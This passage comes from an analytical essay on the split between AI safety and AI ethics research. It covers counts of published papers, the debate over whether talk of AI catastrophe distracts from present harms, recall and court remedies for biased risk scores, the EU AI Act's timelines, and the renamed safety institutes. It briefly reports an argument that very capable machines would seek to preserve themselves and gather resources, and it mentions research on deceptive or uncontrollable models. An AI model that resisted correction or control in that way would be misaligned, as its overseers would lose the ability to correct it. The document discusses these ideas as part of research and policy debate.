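The papers that connect the fields concentrate on values. About 31% deal with moral reasoning and 25% with teaching models what to aim for, compared with about 10% of disengaged papers in each case. None deal with robustness (keeping a system reliable in unusual or hostile conditions), although 20% of disengaged papers do. This gap matters because fixing a pedestrian detector that fails more often on children in the dark requires somebody who understands both robustness and unequal protection.

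### Safety research and race

Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which made up 6.0%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

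Silva and Oduro define safety narrowly, as work on controlling, understanding or securing highly capable systems, because AI companies use a similar definition in their safety policies. They put social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem. They acknowledge that some of the separation between safety and ethics results from this way of classifying the work.

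To avoid this problem, they examined the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, regardless of the field assigned to each. Only three described racial harm in safety terms. This check doesn't rely on the field labels, but its result depends on which words count as safety terms. Someone who considers discrimination a safety problem may still write "bias" and "unfair".

Silva and Oduro also compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for papers that appear in both collections:

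| Roytburg and Miller's label | Silva and Oduro: ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics (2,091 papers) | 81% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Safety (1,882 papers) | 10% | 27% | 31% | 32% |

The two definitions agree on most ethics papers but on only about a quarter of safety papers. Whether safety research has recently overtaken ethics therefore depends on the definition. Under Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, there were almost as many papers in one field as in the other over the whole period. Under the narrower one, there were about half as many safety papers as ethics papers, but safety grew much faster.

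Safety papers seldom mention people, and concern about catastrophe does not explain why, because only 28 of the papers (1.3%) dealt mainly with deceptive models, dangerous capabilities, biological threats or ways to control an uncooperative system. Most of the rest were about examining the inner workings of models, attacking models to find weaknesses, or training them to behave better. The survey of 93 researchers in *Studying People to Study AI* suggests another explanation: technical researchers tended to value studies of human participants less than their colleagues did, and they worked across disciplines less often. Some of the division may therefore be between researchers who study models and those who study their users.

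This division can leave harm undetected. Silva and Oduro list papers showing that software meant to reduce toxic language harms racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of abusive posts, but also blocks 3% of harmless posts in standard English and 9% of those in African American English. A safety team that checks only how many abusive posts are blocked would approve the filter. Someone also has to measure how many harmless posts are blocked in each dialect and tell the team before release, rather than present the results at a different conference a year later.

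### Does fear of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction diverts attention and money from people AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called on people to stop discussing a future AI doomsday while AI poses risks now. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that people may come to accept present harms as necessary to prevent an apocalypse.

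*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the critics' argument. They say that fear of catastrophe makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment. They say it also gives technology executives a leading role in policy, lets companies discuss future systems instead of their current products, and encourages politicians to write laws for machines that do not exist yet. They conclude that if these things happen, present harms get less attention.

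Swoboda and colleagues find little support for these steps. The release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm, and executives have long dominated policy in other industries. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. That example is now weaker because in 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Silva and Oduro cite as part of a shift in focus towards catastrophic risk. One of Swoboda's co-authors also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has received over $600 million for work on existential risk, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

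Häggström (2024), a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, gives two replies to the critics in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. The first is that the total amount of attention and money need not be fixed. Suppose safety research gets $30 million a year and ethics research gets $70 million. If funders double the money for safety without spending more overall, ethics falls to $40 million. But if alarm about AI raises total spending to $150 million, the same doubling leaves ethics with $90 million, even though its share falls from 70% to 60%.

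Häggström cites an analysis by Grunewald which found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose in 2023, after two widely publicised letters about catastrophic risk. Silva and Oduro's counts also fit a growing total of research better than a fixed one, because ethics papers increased from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 while safety papers increased even faster. Neither source establishes how much ethics research there would have been without the alarm about catastrophic risk.

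Häggström's second reply is that critics cannot avoid asking whether the catastrophic risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a critic he quotes, has called it a ghost story. If she is right, spending on it is wasteful even if ethics loses nothing. Häggström argues that evolution is unlikely to have reached the limit of possible intelligence, and that almost any goal would give a very capable machine reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. If he is right, it would be reckless to stop discussing the danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* challenges recent versions of the argument that such machines would seek power. But even a real danger would not settle how to divide a limited budget, because work on ethics would still need funding.

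Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news changes what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about catastrophe, others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered more likely.

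In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had seen the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The evidence is therefore a little less clear than the paper's title suggests.

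Reading five headlines is also different from following the news for years, and the experiments measured opinions rather than budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A minister could remain just as worried about biased risk scores and still give the year's only grant to a project on rogue AI.

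### Recalls and court challenges

American law separates the two kinds of failure more sharply than researchers do. If a car has a safety defect, its maker must recall and repair every affected vehicle. The regulator can act without proving that anybody meant harm or waiting for a victim to sue. Crash investigators can reconstruct what happened and publish their findings, as the NTSB did after Elaine Herzberg's death, so that other companies can learn from the crash.

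A defendant who objects to a risk score usually has to challenge it in their own case. Eric Loomis did so in Wisconsin after a judge considered his COMPAS score at sentencing. He argued that he could not check a secret formula, that the score described groups rather than him, and that it used his sex as a factor. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court ruled against him. It allowed judges to consider such scores as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It also required that judges receive written warnings about the scores' limits, including doubts about how they classify minority offenders, but it did not require anyone to correct the score.

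A constitutional claim of racial discrimination also requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court considered a study showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences but upheld Warren McCleskey's sentence because he had not proved that anyone in his case acted with such a purpose. The error rates ProPublica reported would probably not be enough either. Some American laws, such as those on employment, do allow challenges to unequal effects without proof of intent.

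| | Vehicle safety law | Due-process law | Constitutional discrimination law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually acts | The regulator or the maker | The defendant | The person treated unequally |
| What they must show | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk | An unfair procedure | A discriminatory purpose |
| What success can bring | Repair of every affected car | A new hearing in one case | An end to the decision or practice |

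Each approach could fill gaps in the other. Broward County's high scores overstated women's risk of reoffending, and a regulator with recall powers could have made Northpointe correct the fault for every woman at once. But a recall gives nobody a hearing, which a defendant may need to show that an arrest in her file belongs to someone else. Vehicle law has a gap too. If a car fails to detect children more often than adults, the regulator asks whether the danger to children is unreasonable, without comparing it to the danger to adults.

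### One European law for safety and rights

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of failure. Its aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and it borrows its method from product-safety rules like those for toys and lifts. Before selling a "high-risk" system, the maker must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and rights, test the system, and certify that it meets the requirements. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* contrasts these binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators had relied on.

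The AI Act leaves self-driving cars mostly to separate vehicle rules. Risk scores used in policing or justice can count as high-risk under the Act, which also bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Recommender systems on the largest platforms come mainly under the Digital Services Act, though the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques also applies to them.

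Many of the duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now runs to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give these dates:

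| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as manipulative techniques and social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation and copyright duties for makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties to tell people they are dealing with AI and to disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
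| High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit, policing and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 |

A company selling a risk score in December 2026 therefore does not yet have to do the Act's joint assessment of safety and rights, though it must still obey other laws on discrimination and data protection. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The Act treats systems meant for public authorities separately.

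The Omnibus made fairness testing easier. According to Mondaq, makers and users of AI systems in general may now process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Previously, only makers of high-risk systems could do so. For example, an auditor must know defendants' race to compare error rates by race.

### Can a product test protect a right?

Product testing works well for hazards that a maker can measure before sale and reduce to an acceptable level. For example, a lift manufacturer can load a cable until it breaks. Testing protects rights less well, because each person holds them individually. If a risk score uses the wrong person's criminal record for 2 in every 1,000 defendants, an engineer might accept that error rate, but each affected defendant still needs a way to correct the record.

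Whether a court may limit someone's rights also depends on its reasons, its alternatives and how it uses the score. The maker cannot test for every use in advance. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets makers assess their own systems, so a company may decide whether its product adequately protects the rights of people who are not its customers.

The Act partly answers this objection. Public bodies will have to assess how their use of certain high-risk systems affects people's rights, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions. The Act also leaves existing rights law in place. Testing has an advantage over lawsuits because it can reveal that a score overstates women's risk before anyone goes to jail. But passing the test should not prevent a defendant from challenging the score in court.

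### New names for the safety institutes

Governments can also change what counts as safety by changing what their specialists study. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with plans to examine effects on society as well as dangerous capabilities. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons development, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

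In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work on voluntary standards and national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Wired had reported in March that new agreements with the institute's outside partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness. The agreements instead asked partners to reduce "ideological bias", which seems to mean political slant in a model's answers rather than unequal treatment of people.

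These decisions give the distraction argument some support, since the British government explicitly put bias outside the institute's focus when it turned the institute towards security. But the American government removed "safety" as well as fairness, so fear of human extinction is a poor explanation for its decision. A narrow remit can also be reasonable if another body checks for discrimination and has the access and expertise to do it. Britain's equality regulator can enforce discrimination law, but unlike the institute, it does not routinely test new models before release. If an employer uses a model to sort job applications, the government may therefore know how well it writes malware but not whether it rejects women more often than equally qualified men.
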